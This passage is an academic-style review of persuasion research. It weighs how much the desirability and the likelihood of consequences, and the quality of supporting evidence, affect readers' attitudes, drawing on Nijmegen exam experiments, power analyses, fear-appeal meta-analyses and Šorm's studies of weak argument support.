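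Their other explanation, which Areni and Lutz also gave, is that likelihood is harder to judge than desirability. They support it with Schellens and de Jong's analysis of public information brochures, whose writers argued for likelihood more often than for desirability. Nobody needs persuading that cancer is bad, so the writers often didn't mention it. This seems right about desirability, but it fits poorly with the idea that readers overlook evidence. If the writers were competent, they presumably argued for likelihood because they expected readers to doubt it.

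### Asking about one argument at a time

After the students had rated the exam, Hustinx and colleagues checked whether they had noticed the differences between the versions. On a five-point scale, students rated the desirability of the more desirable consequences at 4.15 and that of the less desirable ones at 2.07. They rated the likelihood of consequences with better support at 2.63 and that of consequences with poorer support at 2.89. The difference in likelihood wasn't significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one intended.

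So perhaps the supposedly better support was no better, or perhaps the students hadn't noticed or had forgotten that it was. The likelihood questions were harder than the desirability questions. A student can say how desirable higher grades are without having read the article, but to say how likely the exam is to raise grades, she may have to remember the article's evidence.

Hustinx and colleagues repeated the procedure with 120 new first-year students. They interrupted the text before the arguments and asked readers to rate each argument for desirability and likelihood as they came to it. The desirability ratings hardly changed, at 4.15 for the more desirable consequences and 2.04 for the less desirable ones. But these students rated consequences with better support as significantly more likely (2.91) than those with poorer support (2.55). In an earlier pretest, 20 students who saw the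 better and poorer versions side by side could also tell them apart.

The follow-up rules out the least interesting explanation for the null result, that readers found the two kinds of support equally good. People like the participants could see the difference when asked to judge the support. The follow-up can't show whether they would then use that difference in forming an attitude, because these students did not rate the exam. Ideally, half of them would have been asked for their attitude after the ratings, to see whether students who had just judged the evidence went on to use it.

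Even with the better support, the rating of 2.91 was slightly below the middle of the scale. Students who had just read about a large study or six other universities still weren't sure that the exam would do what the article said.

### A large change and a small one

In the follow-up, changing the consequences moved desirability ratings by 2.11 points (4.15 versus 2.04), while changing the evidence moved likelihood ratings by 0.36 points (2.91 versus 2.55). Both scales ran from 1 to 5, so the experiment changed desirability nearly six times as much as likelihood.

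These two changes are unlikely to have affected attitudes equally. One can allow for the difference by dividing the change in attitude by the change in the rating.

| | Change in attitude | Change in rating | Attitude change per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | 0.45 | 2.11 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

By this calculation, a one-point change in likelihood changed attitudes about three and a half times as much as a one-point change in desirability, which reverses Hustinx and colleagues' conclusion.

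The 0.75 deserves little weight because the attitude change of 0.27 it is based on wasn't significant. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from about −0.15 to 0.69. Dividing both ends by 0.36 gives a range of about −0.4 to 1.9 per point, which includes every plausible value for desirability.

The 0.36 also comes from different students, who rated the arguments one at a time. The students whose attitudes are in the table probably noticed the evidence less. Their own likelihood ratings differed by 0.26 in the wrong direction, and dividing by that number would imply, absurdly, that attitudes improve as the benefits become less likely. In addition, the step from 2 to 3 on a desirability scale may not be as big as the step from 2 to 3 on a likelihood scale.

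The calculation does show that the experiment could reveal little about the relative importance of the two parts. If likelihood and desirability mattered exactly equally, so that a point of either was worth 0.21, changing the evidence would have moved attitudes by 0.36 × 0.21, or about 0.08 on a seven-point scale. A good chance of detecting that effect would require about 3,500 readers for each kind of evidence, and Hustinx and colleagues had 60. Even with equal weights, the experiment would very probably have produced the same result, with a significant effect of desirability and none of likelihood.

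A defender of the original conclusion could reply that the small change supports it. Going from a large study to one student's opinion is about as big a drop in evidence as an ordinary article could contain, yet it lowered perceived likelihood by only a third of a point, even among students who were focusing on it. If evidence can't shift belief by more than that, then in practice persuasion will depend mostly on desirability.

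This answer helps someone who writes public information leaflets decide whether to look for a better benefit or a better study, but it is less useful for judging whether readers respond to reasons. Evidence might shift belief only slightly because readers are careless, or because they already have sensible views about what exams do. A student who has sat exams for ten years has some basis for doubting that one more would improve the teaching, and a survey she has never heard of shouldn't change her mind very much. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to know how much the evidence should have changed her mind.

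### What 60 readers per version can detect

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With n readers per version and the usual 5% significance threshold, the smallest effect that meets this standard is about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. In the second experiment, 60 students read each kind of evidence, so this minimum was 0.51 standard deviations. The students' attitudes had a standard deviation of about 1.15 within each version, so the minimum was about 0.59 points.

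The effect of desirability was 0.45, too small for the experiment to detect reliably. If that is its true size, Hustinx and colleagues had a 57% chance of getting a significant result, which they did. If the true effect of evidence is the 0.27 they observed, they had about a 25% chance of getting a significant result for it.

The two effects also did not differ significantly from each other. The gap between them is 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.8. Showing that desirability matters more than evidence would require a significant difference between the two effects, not just one significant result and one non-significant result.

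O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, give a useful standard for how large an effect to expect. They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies, of choices that writers of persuasive messages have to make, such as whether to use humour or mention the other side. They expressed each effect as a correlation r between the version people read and how far it persuaded them. The median across the 30 choices was 0.10. For strong versus weak arguments, the mean was 0.19, based on 13 studies with 1,684 participants.

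On this scale, the effect of desirability in the second Nijmegen experiment was about 0.19, which matches the average difference between strong and weak arguments. The effect of evidence was about 0.12, slightly larger than the effect of a typical message choice. An experiment with 60 readers per version could reliably detect only effects of 0.25 or more, and 29 of the 30 averages in the review were smaller. It would therefore probably miss most of the effects that persuasion researchers have established.

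The review also found that messages with more evidence persuaded people more than messages with less, with a mean r of 0.225 across 31 studies. The amount of evidence was one of only two choices, out of 30, for which O'Keefe and Hoeken could expect nearly every new study to come out in the same direction. Readers could be impressed by the number of statistics without checking their quality, but the result still makes it harder to believe that they generally fail to take evidence in.

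### Better evidence for a bad consequence

The second experiment has another problem that more participants would not have solved. Fear of failure is a drawback of an exam, so better evidence should raise attitudes among students who read about higher grades and lower them among students who read about fear of failure. Hustinx and colleagues tested the effect of evidence by averaging over both groups, so the two responses can cancel out.

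Fishbein's formula gives a rough idea of how fully the effects could cancel. If 3, the middle of the desirability scale, is neutral, the more desirable consequences, rated 4.15, have a value of +1.15, and the less desirable ones, rated 2.07, have a value of −0.93. Suppose better evidence raises a student's belief in each consequence from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Consequence | Value | Worth at 0.4 | Worth at 0.6 | Effect of better evidence |
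|---|---|---|---|---|
| More desirable | +1.15 | +0.46 | +0.69 | +0.23 |
| Less desirable | −0.93 | −0.37 | −0.56 | −0.19 |
| Average of the two | | | | +0.02 |

These students weigh the evidence exactly according to the formula, yet the average effect of evidence is almost zero. A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the students had ignored the evidence.

Hustinx and colleagues recognised part of this difficulty in a note, where they defend fear of failure as a weak argument in favour of the exam because it may spur students to study harder. They add that longer lectures can also count as a benefit. The students' ratings suggest that few of them saw these consequences that way. The defence may still hold, because students were asked how desirable each consequence was, and a student might have used a 2 to mean "slightly desirable". In that case the cancellation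 would disappear, though better evidence would still strengthen the arguments about these consequences less than those about the attractive ones. Hoeken later co-wrote *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, which criticises the use of weak arguments that are really counterarguments.

The average attitude in each version shows whether any cancellation took place.

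| Consequences | Involvement | Better support | Poorer support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More desirable | Low | 4.36 | 3.68 | +0.68 |
| More desirable | High | 4.00 | 3.83 | +0.17 |
| Less desirable | Low | 3.83 | 3.33 | +0.50 |
| Less desirable | High | 3.33 | 3.55 | −0.22 |

The formula predicts that both of the lower differences will be negative, but only the last one is. Averaged over involvement, better evidence raised attitudes by 0.43 for the more desirable consequences and by 0.14 for the less desirable ones. The second figure is smaller, as predicted, but it should be below zero. The drawbacks may therefore have weakened the effect of evidence, but they didn't reverse it.

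Even this is uncertain. Each row compares two groups of about 15 students, and none of the differences reaches the roughly 0.8 needed for significance. The proper test of the sign problem is whether the effect of evidence depends on the desirability of the consequence, and Hustinx and colleagues don't report one. Based on their averages, the effect differs by about 0.28 between the two kinds of consequence, and this difference would also have to be about 0.8 to be significant.

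Among students who read about consequences they wanted, better evidence improved attitudes by 0.43, almost as much as better consequences did in the experiment as a whole (0.45). With only 30 students for each kind of evidence, this effect isn't significant either, but these students don't seem to have been indifferent to the quality of the evidence.

Better evidence raised the uninvolved students' attitudes by 0.59 on average but made practically no difference to the involved students, which is the opposite of what the elaboration likelihood model predicts. It raised the uninvolved students' attitudes by 0.50 even when the evidence was for a drawback. This may well be chance. If it isn't, perhaps students who weren't thinking very hard took the mention of a large study as a sign that the proposal was serious, whatever the study had found. An experiment with only attractive consequences could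 not have distinguished them from students who were weighing the evidence.

The sign problem also affects the result for desirability. Students who read that the exam would bring more fear of failure and longer lectures rated it 3.51 on average on a seven-point scale, and those who read that it would bring better grades and more money rated it 3.96. That is a small difference for such different prospects. Most students probably disliked the idea of another exam whatever the article said, and more than half of their listed thoughts (138 of 265) were negative. That would have left little room for any argument to affect their ratings.

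None of this applies to the first experiment, in which all three consequences were attractive and the evidence still had no visible effect. But that experiment had just 30 students for each kind of evidence, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. If good and bad evidence differed in persuasiveness by as much as strong and weak arguments do on average, an experiment this small would miss the difference about two times in three. Reliably detecting an effect of r = 0.10, the typical size in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, would take about 390 readers for each version.

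## American experiments on truth and desirability, and O'Keefe's review of consequence-based appeals

In Nijmegen, Hustinx and colleagues asked students about likelihood and desirability only to check their messages, and measured persuasion with a single attitude score. Ted J. Smith, who studied communication at Michigan State University, had argued in 1972 that such a score was the wrong measure. In his thesis, *The Effects of Truth and Desirability Evidence on Judgements of the Truth*, he made separate ratings of truth and desirability the main result.

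### One score or two

Teachers of rhetoric had long told speakers that evidence makes people believe them. By 1972, some twenty years of experiments had given this only mixed support. Several researchers had found that a speech with evidence changed attitudes more than one with unsupported assertions, and several others had found no difference.

Smith thought the attitude scales were partly to blame. Experimenters strengthened the evidence that a claim was true, then asked people how good or bad, or how pleasant or unpleasant, they found the proposal. Good evidence might convince a student that her university would find a lot of drugs by searching dormitory rooms, but if she hated the idea of the searches, she might still rate them as bad and unpleasant. The experimenter would report that the evidence had no effect, although it had changed what she believed.

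Experimenters need a separate rating of belief even if, as the expectancy-value formula predicts, good evidence for a consequence a student wants raises the single score. Without that rating, when the score doesn't move, they can't tell whether the evidence failed to change her belief or the new belief failed to change her attitude. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether people respond to reasons.

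Smith also complained that many messages "without evidence" contained some evidence. In one experiment, a speaker cited the United States Office of Education for the claim that 25.4% of classrooms were obsolete. In the version without evidence, the speaker said that a very large percentage of classrooms were obsolete. A listener who trusted the speaker would have learned much the same thing from either version.

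### Searching dormitories for drugs

Smith tested arguments about a proposal that university administrators must have the right to search students' rooms for drugs. Each student read two four-sentence paragraphs, one for the proposal and one against it. Each paragraph contained truth evidence (facts from two authorities), desirability evidence (the same authorities' opinions that the searches would be good or bad), or no evidence (only the authorities' definitions of some terms). Smith made up all the evidence so that nobody could have seen it before.

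This gave nine combinations, which Smith distributed at random among 273 students. They rated the truth of the proposal from 1 ("0–10% true") to 10 ("91–100% true") and its desirability from 1 to 4. Each cell below shows the average truth rating, then the average desirability rating.

| Evidence for searches | No evidence against | Desirability evidence against | Truth evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
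| None | 3.0 / 1.60 | 1.4 / 1.17 | 2.1 / 1.38 |
| Desirability | 2.9 / 1.71 | 1.8 / 1.24 | 2.8 / 1.38 |
| Truth | 2.3 / 1.48 | 2.1 / 1.42 | 3.0 / 1.76 |

In the top row, desirability evidence against the searches significantly lowered the truth rating, from 3.0 to 1.4. Truth evidence lowered it only to 2.1, probably too little to be significant with groups of this size. So the opinion that searches were undesirable did more to convince students that the proposal was false than facts did. Smith had predicted this, on the theory that people's desires shape what they take to be true.

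A simpler explanation is that Smith's truth question was about what ought to happen, since it asked how true it was that administrators *must* have this right. Likelihood in Fishbein's formula is the chance that the searches would lead to some consequence, such as getting drug users into treatment. A student who learns that searches would violate her rights has good reason, without any wishful thinking, to say it is false that administrators must have this right. The truth ratings are therefore less informative about likelihood than their name suggests.

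The two ratings were also correlated (0.53 across all the students), and truth evidence seemed to affect desirability ratings as well, which Smith had not expected. Ratings had little room to fall, because 38% of the students who read no evidence on either side chose the lowest point on both scales.

Smith predicted that desirability ratings would be lower in the three groups that read desirability evidence against the searches than in the other six. Of the 18 comparisons between these groups, 16 came out as predicted. He calculated the probability of this result by chance as below one in a thousand, but he treated the comparisons as independent, although they reuse the same nine groups. A test on the ranks of the nine groups gives a probability of about one in twenty.

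### The same messages after a course in argument

Over the next three weeks, the students took a short course in argument. They read about Stephen Toulmin's model, which separates a claim from the data for it and the reasoning that connects them, then wrote their own cases and took an exam. Smith again randomly assigned the same messages, this time to 166 students from these classes, most of whom had taken part the first time.

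He expected the training to help students keep truth and desirability apart and so lower the correlation between the two ratings, but the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.56. The earlier pattern also reversed just as strongly, with only two of the 18 comparisons on desirability coming out as predicted. The desirability evidence that had lowered the truth rating from 3.0 to 1.4 now went with a higher rating, 3.00 compared with 2.35 for students who had read no evidence.

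Smith suspected that the students already knew the messages. This could explain why the evidence stopped working, but it doesn't really explain why the order of the groups reversed. With about 20 students per combination, chance seems at least as good an explanation, and if it could have this much effect in the second round, it could also have produced much of the first round's result. Smith's data have held up less well than his argument about measurement.

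### Arguments that are good but unlikely

Johnson, Smith-McLallen and colleagues (2004) reported a more direct comparison in *Truth or Consequences*, a chapter in *Resistance and Persuasion*, edited by Knowles and Linn. Johnson and colleagues suspected that what researchers call argument quality is mostly desirability and has little to do with logic.

The research began with seven earlier studies that had measured how far a message moved people from their initial attitudes. Most experimenters only compare strong messages with weak ones, so they can't tell whether the weak ones persuaded a little, had no effect or backfired. Among readers who opposed a proposal that would affect them, strong arguments made attitudes more favourable and weak arguments made them less favourable. Among readers who already favoured the proposal, weak arguments increased support as much as strong ones did.

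Johnson and colleagues then asked 38 students to rate 24 common arguments for the senior comprehensive exam. Each student rated all the arguments on only one scale, either strength, desirability or likelihood, so that answers on one scale couldn't influence answers on another. Across the arguments, strength correlated 0.81 with desirability and −0.08 with likelihood. The product of desirability and likelihood predicted strength no better than desirability alone. They found the same basic pattern in five more studies, some of which used arguments from websites about real issues such as relations between the United States and Arab countries.

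With only 24 arguments, the correlation for likelihood could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, but even the top of that range is well below the correlation for desirability. So the students who rated strength were largely rating how much they liked the consequence. The result is weaker evidence of how they would rate arguments that differed widely in likelihood, because Petty and his colleagues had not chosen these arguments to differ in that way. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a wider range might produce larger effects.

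For the next experiment they used the ratings to pick arguments that were good or bad and likely or unlikely.

| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Prestigious universities use such exams to maintain academic excellence | Schools with the exams attract bigger and better-known recruiters |
| Bad | The exams are hard, which prepares students for later competition | Most students would welcome the risk of failing as a challenge |

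Students read two arguments of one kind and then reported their attitude to the exam. Good arguments persuaded them whether likely or unlikely, but bad arguments persuaded them only if likely. The average attitude was negative only among students who read arguments that were both bad and unlikely.

The bad and likely arguments should have done worst under Fishbein's formula, which gives a drawback more weight when it is more certain. Johnson and colleagues compare these arguments to nasty medicine, which people swallow for a later benefit. They attribute the success of the good but unlikely arguments to wishful thinking.

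The consequence in the "bad but likely" argument is hardly bad. The exam's difficulty is a drawback, but preparation for later life is a benefit, and a reader who believes in the benefit has a reason to support the exam. In the last argument, the "unlikely" part is the claim that students would welcome the risk of failing, since an exam clearly brings that risk. The four kinds of argument therefore differ in more than the formula's two factors, which makes the experiment a poor test of the formula.

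In a third experiment, 167 students read only unlikely arguments. Good arguments again produced more favourable attitudes than bad ones, and neither how much the exam would affect the reader nor how credible the source was made a difference. Although the researchers had chosen the two sets to be equally unlikely, students judged the good arguments more likely. This may be wishful thinking again, or the twelve students who supplied the original likelihood ratings may have been too few to reveal a real difference.

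The fourth experiment kept desirability roughly constant and varied the likelihood of reasons for raising tuition fees. In the least likely version, the money would pay for course supplies and a private bathroom in every dormitory room. In the most likely version, it would pay for more teachers and better food. Likelihood had no significant effect on the 107 students. But with about 36 readers for each of the three versions, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two versions only if it was at least about two thirds of a standard deviation.

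Johnson and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation. Animals have to decide quickly whether to approach or avoid something, so a fast sense of good and bad may have evolved long before a slower ability to judge probabilities. They add that nobody had tested this directly. They also expected likelihood to matter more to experts and to people in a sad mood. They mention a 1994 experiment by Wegener, Petty and Klein in which attitudes followed judgements of likelihood, not desirability. All the participants had read strong arguments. Perhaps when all the consequences are attractive, readers disagree mainly about whether they will happen.

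### Does likelihood multiply desirability?

One member of the group, Aaron Smith-McLallen, later varied likelihood and desirability independently in three studies for his dissertation, *Is it true? (When) does it matter?* Both contributed to attitudes and to how strong people thought an argument was, but desirability was more closely related to both outcomes in all three studies. These results fit the expectancy-value model somewhat better than the 2004 results did, because the model requires likelihood to have some effect. It doesn't require likelihood and desirability to have equal effects, since the size of each effect depends on how much each one varies.

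The prediction that likelihood and desirability multiply did worse. Smith-McLallen found that the two mostly did not combine as the model predicts, although people's own judgements of them sometimes did. This exception matters because the formula concerns readers' own judgements, and rewriting a message may hardly change these, as happened in Nijmegen.

A multiplicative effect is also harder to detect than an average effect. Suppose a study has two levels of likelihood, 0.4 and 0.8, and two levels of desirability, +1 and +3. According to the formula, raising the likelihood adds 0.4 to the attitude for the less desirable consequence and 1.2 for the more desirable one, an average of 0.8. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, which is also 0.8. But the estimate of this difference has twice the standard error of the estimate of the average effect, so the study needs four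 times as many people to detect it equally well. When likelihood has a weak effect, an interaction can easily go unnoticed.

If the failure is real, readers may be adding likelihood and desirability where the formula multiplies them. Such a reader gives an argument some credit for being believable and some for describing a good outcome. This works tolerably well for benefits but not for drawbacks. A convincing argument that the exam will make her anxious would improve her opinion of the exam, because she would be judging the quality of the argument rather than what it implies for the decision.

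Smith-McLallen also departs from Fishbein's formula on the shape of the relation between desirability and attitude. The formula makes it a straight line, so each extra point of desirability changes attitude by the same amount. In two of the analyses, a better fit came from a cubic curve, which has a term in e³ and can bend twice. Smith-McLallen relates this to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of choice, in which the value of gains and losses follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest around the point where a loss becomes a gain.

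For illustration, let a consequence with a rating of e be worth e − e³/30. Raising the rating from −1 to +1 then adds 1.9, while raising it from +1 to +3 adds only 1.1, so turning a drawback into a benefit improves an attitude more than enlarging a benefit by the same amount. An experimenter who contrasts higher salaries with greater anxiety is comparing a benefit with a drawback, and so spans the steepest part of the curve. Varying likelihood can't do this, because poor evidence can reduce a benefit's value to zero but can't make it a drawback. This difference may explain part of the advantage of desirability in these experiments.

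### O'Keefe's case for desirability

*The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* makes the broadest argument for desirability. In it, O'Keefe argues that researchers in several apparently separate fields had been varying the desirability of consequences without noticing.

The first of these fields is self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to the impression it makes. High self-monitors respond better to advertisements about a product's image, and low self-monitors to advertisements about its quality. Psychologists had explained this by arguing that attitudes serve different functions for the two groups. O'Keefe thinks that the groups wanting different things from a product is enough to explain the difference.

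O'Keefe treats cultural values in the same way. American audiences prefer an advertisement for a watch that will help them stand out, while Chinese audiences prefer one for a watch that will help them fit in. People also differ in how much they consider the future. In an experiment on diabetes screening, those who thought more about the future were more persuaded when the benefits came late and the drawbacks came early, while the opposite timing persuaded the others more. People differ too in regulatory focus, meaning whether they care more about achieving good outcomes or preventing bad ones. He adds the strong and weak exam arguments to this list, and concludes that the effect of desirability is "perhaps the single best-supported empirical generalization about persuasion".

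Some of this evidence is better than any from the exam arguments. When both kinds of people see the same two watch advertisements and prefer opposite ones, a difference in the quality of the writing or the evidence can't easily explain their preferences. Such a difference could explain the results for the exam arguments, since nearly all students prefer the same ones.

Regulatory focus fits O'Keefe's explanation less well. In one experiment, one message recommended an after-school programme because it would help more children succeed, and another because it would keep more children from failing. These are nearly the same consequence in different words. People may have preferred the wording that matched their outlook because it felt more natural to read, not because they wanted the result more. O'Keefe generally infers from the kind of people in each group that the groups valued the consequences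 differently, and the explanation of regulatory focus depends heavily on that inference.

O'Keefe's review shows that desirability matters, but it was not designed to show that likelihood matters less. He says researchers had given likelihood rather less attention, and he recommends studying it more. The difference in attention is large. A meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais covers 4,228 effect estimates from 604 experiments on matching messages to people's motives and other characteristics. *Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) could cite only a few studies that compared hedges such as "possibly" with firm claims such as "absolutely" in advertisements. Those studies varied stated probability, so even many more of them would not show how readers respond to evidence.

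We can't judge how strong an effect is from a count of studies. We need a field in which researchers have measured both desirability and likelihood many times.

### Severity and vulnerability

Research on fear appeals makes a similar distinction between desirability and likelihood. A fear appeal warns people that something bad may happen if they don't follow its advice. In *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, Ronald Rogers proposed that the effect of a fear appeal depends on how harmful the event is, how probable it is, and how well the recommended action protects against it. He presented the theory as a special case of expectancy-value theory. Health psychologists call the first two factors severity and vulnerability. Severity is how undesirable the event is, and vulnerability is a kind of likelihood.

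Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory*, combined 65 studies of more than 20 health issues, with about 30,000 participants. The average effect across all parts of the theory was 0.52 standard deviations. This is at the top of the range of overall effects, 0.08 to 0.52, that Bigsby (2022) cites from earlier syntheses of fear appeals.

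Brewer (2007) reports the correlation between each of the two parts and what people did or intended to do, along with the correlations from a 1992 review by Harrison, Mullen and Green.

| Review | Vulnerability (likelihood) | Severity (desirability) |
|---|---|---|
| Floyd and colleagues | 0.20 (25 studies) | 0.19 (21 studies) |
| Harrison and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.08 |

In standard deviations, the effects from Floyd and colleagues are roughly 0.41 for vulnerability and 0.39 for severity. These are practically equal, and in the older review vulnerability has the larger effect. Someone who had read only the exam experiments would have expected severity to have a much larger effect than vulnerability.

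These results don't establish that likelihood and desirability have equal weight in general. As Brewer points out, nearly half the studies in the larger review measured intentions, which people don't always carry out. The correlations also depend on how much people's ratings of likelihood and desirability vary. Most people agree that lung cancer is terrible, but they disagree about their own chances of getting it. If smokers rate it close to −3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and put their chances at 0.4 on average, also with a standard deviation of 0.2, then by Fishbein's formula a typical difference in likelihood changes the predicted attitude by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and a typical difference in severity changes it by only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

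With the exam, it could easily be the other way round. Suppose students all give the consequences about a 0.5 chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their desirability averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The figures are then 0.075 for likelihood and 0.5 for desirability, though both groups are using the same formula. So it seems wrong to conclude from the exam experiments that people care little about likelihood, because those experiments mostly used arguments that differed much more in desirability than in likelihood.

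The likelihood in an argument from consequences depends on how well the recommended action works as well as on the person's vulnerability. Someone with a 20% chance of catching flu has no reason to get a vaccine that doesn't work. If the vaccine prevents 60% of cases, it lowers her chance by 12 percentage points, which is the number she should multiply by the severity of flu. A message can make her feel very vulnerable without giving her any reason to think the recommended action would help.

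Finally, the reviews relate people's decisions to the risk they perceive, however they came to perceive it. A smoker may feel vulnerable because she has read a large study or because her uncle died of lung cancer, and she contributes to the correlation in the same way. The correlations are good evidence that perceived likelihood matters to health decisions. They don't show whether better evidence changes perceived likelihood, which depends on readers noticing when the evidence is poor.

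## When readers notice weak support for a consequence

In later studies by Nijmegen researchers, people without training in argumentation judged claims one at a time. Some claims had good support, while the support for others did not meet a specific standard. Readers agreed less with most of the poorly supported claims, so they evidently can notice weak support, but some kinds of weakness made little difference.

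### The tests people know

Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017) first used interviews to find out which standards people have for judging arguments. In *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, they asked 108 people, most of them visitors to a public library, to imagine applying for a job as a minister's speechwriter. Each person made up a strong and a weak argument for one claim, ranked several ready-made arguments for another, and explained these choices.

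People used many of the same tests as argumentation theorists. At least 85% of those who judged arguments from authority considered whether the source was an expert and whether the source was trustworthy. Of the 22 people who judged arguments from consequences, all considered how desirable the consequence was, and 20 considered whether the action would bring it about. One of them doubted that a social work placement would keep many pupils from dropping out of school.

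People may know these tests but not apply them when they are only deciding whether to agree. Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012), in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, therefore had 235 people rate how far they accepted 30 claims that a consequence was desirable. Each claim was supported by an analogy, an authority or a further consequence, and the researchers rewrote these arguments so that some failed a test for their type.

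According to Schellens and colleagues, people accepted a claim less when the authority was untrustworthy, the statement was out of date, or the further consequence was not desirable. They also accepted it less when the two cases in an analogy differed in ways that mattered. For example, one claim in the interviews was that a convicted murderer should not receive a state pension in prison. Another murderer losing his disability benefit in prison is a fairly close analogy, but a naughty child getting no sweets is a poor one.

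Readers did not always accept an argument less when an authority lacked expertise or when it was doubtful that an action would bring about the further consequence. So for arguments from consequences, readers responded to desirability but not reliably to likelihood, as in the exam experiments. Nearly everyone in the interviews had asked whether the action would work, so a missing standard does not explain this result. Schellens and colleagues suggest that some of the changes to the arguments may have been too subtle.

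### Changing the support and nothing else

Hoeken, Šorm and Schellens published a companion study on likelihood in 2014. Šorm (2010), in *The good, the bad and the persuasive*, describes in detail what is presumably the same experiment. Each of the 187 participants read 34 short texts. Most of the texts gave an argument of a sentence or two, followed by the claim that an action leads to a consequence. Participants rated their agreement with the claim from 1 to 7. Different participants read different support for the same claim, and nobody saw two versions of the same argument.

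Šorm chose claims on which people had no firm opinion. In a pretest, 40 people rated 70 claims presented without arguments, and Šorm used only those with an average rating between 3 and 5.

One claim was that sales representatives feel more involved with their company when they have new media to use outside the office, such as an online laptop. In the strong version, the source was Dr Masha van Rijn, who had written a doctoral thesis on new media and business administration and worked for the Department of Trade and Industry. In the weaker versions, she was still a student, had written her thesis on law and economics, or worked for an internet provider that would profit from the idea. In another weaker version, she said only that representatives would work somewhat more intensively, which isn't quite the same as feeling more involved.

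Other texts argued from cause to effect or from examples. One claimed that playing Mozart would raise a furniture shop's turnover, either because it puts customers in a better mood or because they stay longer and listen. Other versions said instead that shops usually profit from playing classical music, or from playing popular music, which is a weaker reason to play Mozart. Another text claimed that ball sports help people with a balance disorder, using as its example either handball, a typical ball sport, or water polo, an untypical one.

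| Weakness in the support | Agreement without it | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert has an interest in the claim | 4.43 | 4.17 |
| The cause is not enough to produce the effect | 4.33 | 3.97 |
| The evidence concerns a different cause | 4.01 | 3.42 |
| The evidence concerns a different effect | 4.01 | 3.65 |
| There is one example instead of two | 3.83 | 3.58 |
| The examples are untypical | 3.78 | 3.63 |

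All these differences were significant, although the one for untypical examples was significant only in a one-sided test. The result for the interested expert is also less secure, because the five versions did not differ significantly when tested together. The expert result became clearer when Šorm left out the texts in which readers had not noticed the intended differences.

Because the action and the consequence stayed the same, desirability cannot explain these results. The experiment was also much more likely than the earlier ones in Nijmegen to detect an effect of support, since every participant read both strong and weak arguments. Judging from Šorm's test of insufficient causes, it could reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.32 points, while the second exam experiment, which used a scale of the same length, needed a difference of at least 0.59.

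The effects are still small. The largest, 0.59 points, is about a tenth of the scale's range, and better evidence changed likelihood ratings by a similar proportion in the follow-up to the second exam experiment.

Participants rated only whether the consequence would follow. Šorm did not ask whether companies should buy their representatives laptops, so the experiment shows that support can change perceived likelihood, but not that this change affects attitudes towards an action.

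### Why expertise made no difference

Readers agreed with Masha van Rijn about as much when she was a student, or when her doctorate was in the wrong field, as when she was a real expert. This is odd, because expertise was one of the tests people had used most often in the interviews. When Šorm later asked participants how competent the sources were, they rated sources with a doctorate in the wrong field as less competent in all but two of the texts.

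Šorm suggests several explanations. People may have noticed the difference only when the later question pointed it out, or they may have thought that trustworthiness mattered more. They may also have been modest, since someone who knows nothing about sales representatives might hesitate to dismiss a student who has at least studied the subject.

The change in expertise may also have deserved only a small response, since a doctor of law and economics at the Department of Trade and Industry presumably knows something about companies. Šorm had made a larger change in a pilot experiment, comparing a researcher with a doctorate who had written a report on the ageing population with a schoolteacher who had written a letter to a newspaper about it. With changes of this size, readers responded to expertise when the claim was about what ought to be done, but still not when it was about a fact. Each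 combination appeared in only one text, though, so the difference between the two kinds of claim may come from the particular texts.

### A study or a story

Hoeken and Hustinx compared statistics with anecdotes in three experiments published in 2009. Statistics persuaded people more when the argument was a generalisation. An anecdote was just as persuasive when the argument was an analogy from one case to a similar one, but statistics were more persuasive again when the two cases were dissimilar.

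This is roughly how a careful reader should respond. Suppose a town council wants to know whether cultural centres usually make money. One profitable centre is very weak evidence that they do. But if the council wants to know whether a centre would make money in its own town, the accounts of a centre in a similar town nearby may be as useful as a national average.

The exam arguments were perhaps somewhere in between. A Nijmegen student wondering how an oral exam would affect her own grades could reasonably learn something from another student who had taken one. If so, the testimony in the second exam experiment was better evidence than a specialist in argumentation would think.

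Outside these experiments, anecdotes tend to be more persuasive than statistics when the subject is emotional, such as a serious threat to the reader's own health.

### Conditions that make weak support easier to see

In Šorm's texts, the support was next to its conclusion, and people rated that conclusion straight away. Students in the exam experiments rated the exam only after reading a whole article and listing their thoughts. They had more to keep in mind, and many things besides the evidence could affect their rating.

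But readers sometimes do notice the evidence in a longer text. In *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence* (2001), Hoeken gave 324 people a newspaper article claiming that a new cultural centre would be profitable. Statistical evidence convinced them more than an anecdote or a causal explanation did. If Hoeken divided the readers evenly, about 108 saw each kind of evidence, nearly twice as many as in the second exam experiment.

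Explicit comparison probably helps more. The interviewees saw several arguments, as did the students in the exam pretest who could tell better evidence from poorer. Someone who reads only one student's story has to think of the missing large study herself. But comparison isn't essential, since Šorm's participants responded to several kinds of weakness without seeing a better version of the same argument.

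Readers may also look harder for flaws when they want to reject the conclusion. In the studies that Johnson and colleagues reviewed, only opponents of a proposal responded very differently to strong and weak arguments, but many of the weak arguments described unattractive consequences.

### How far evidence should move a reader

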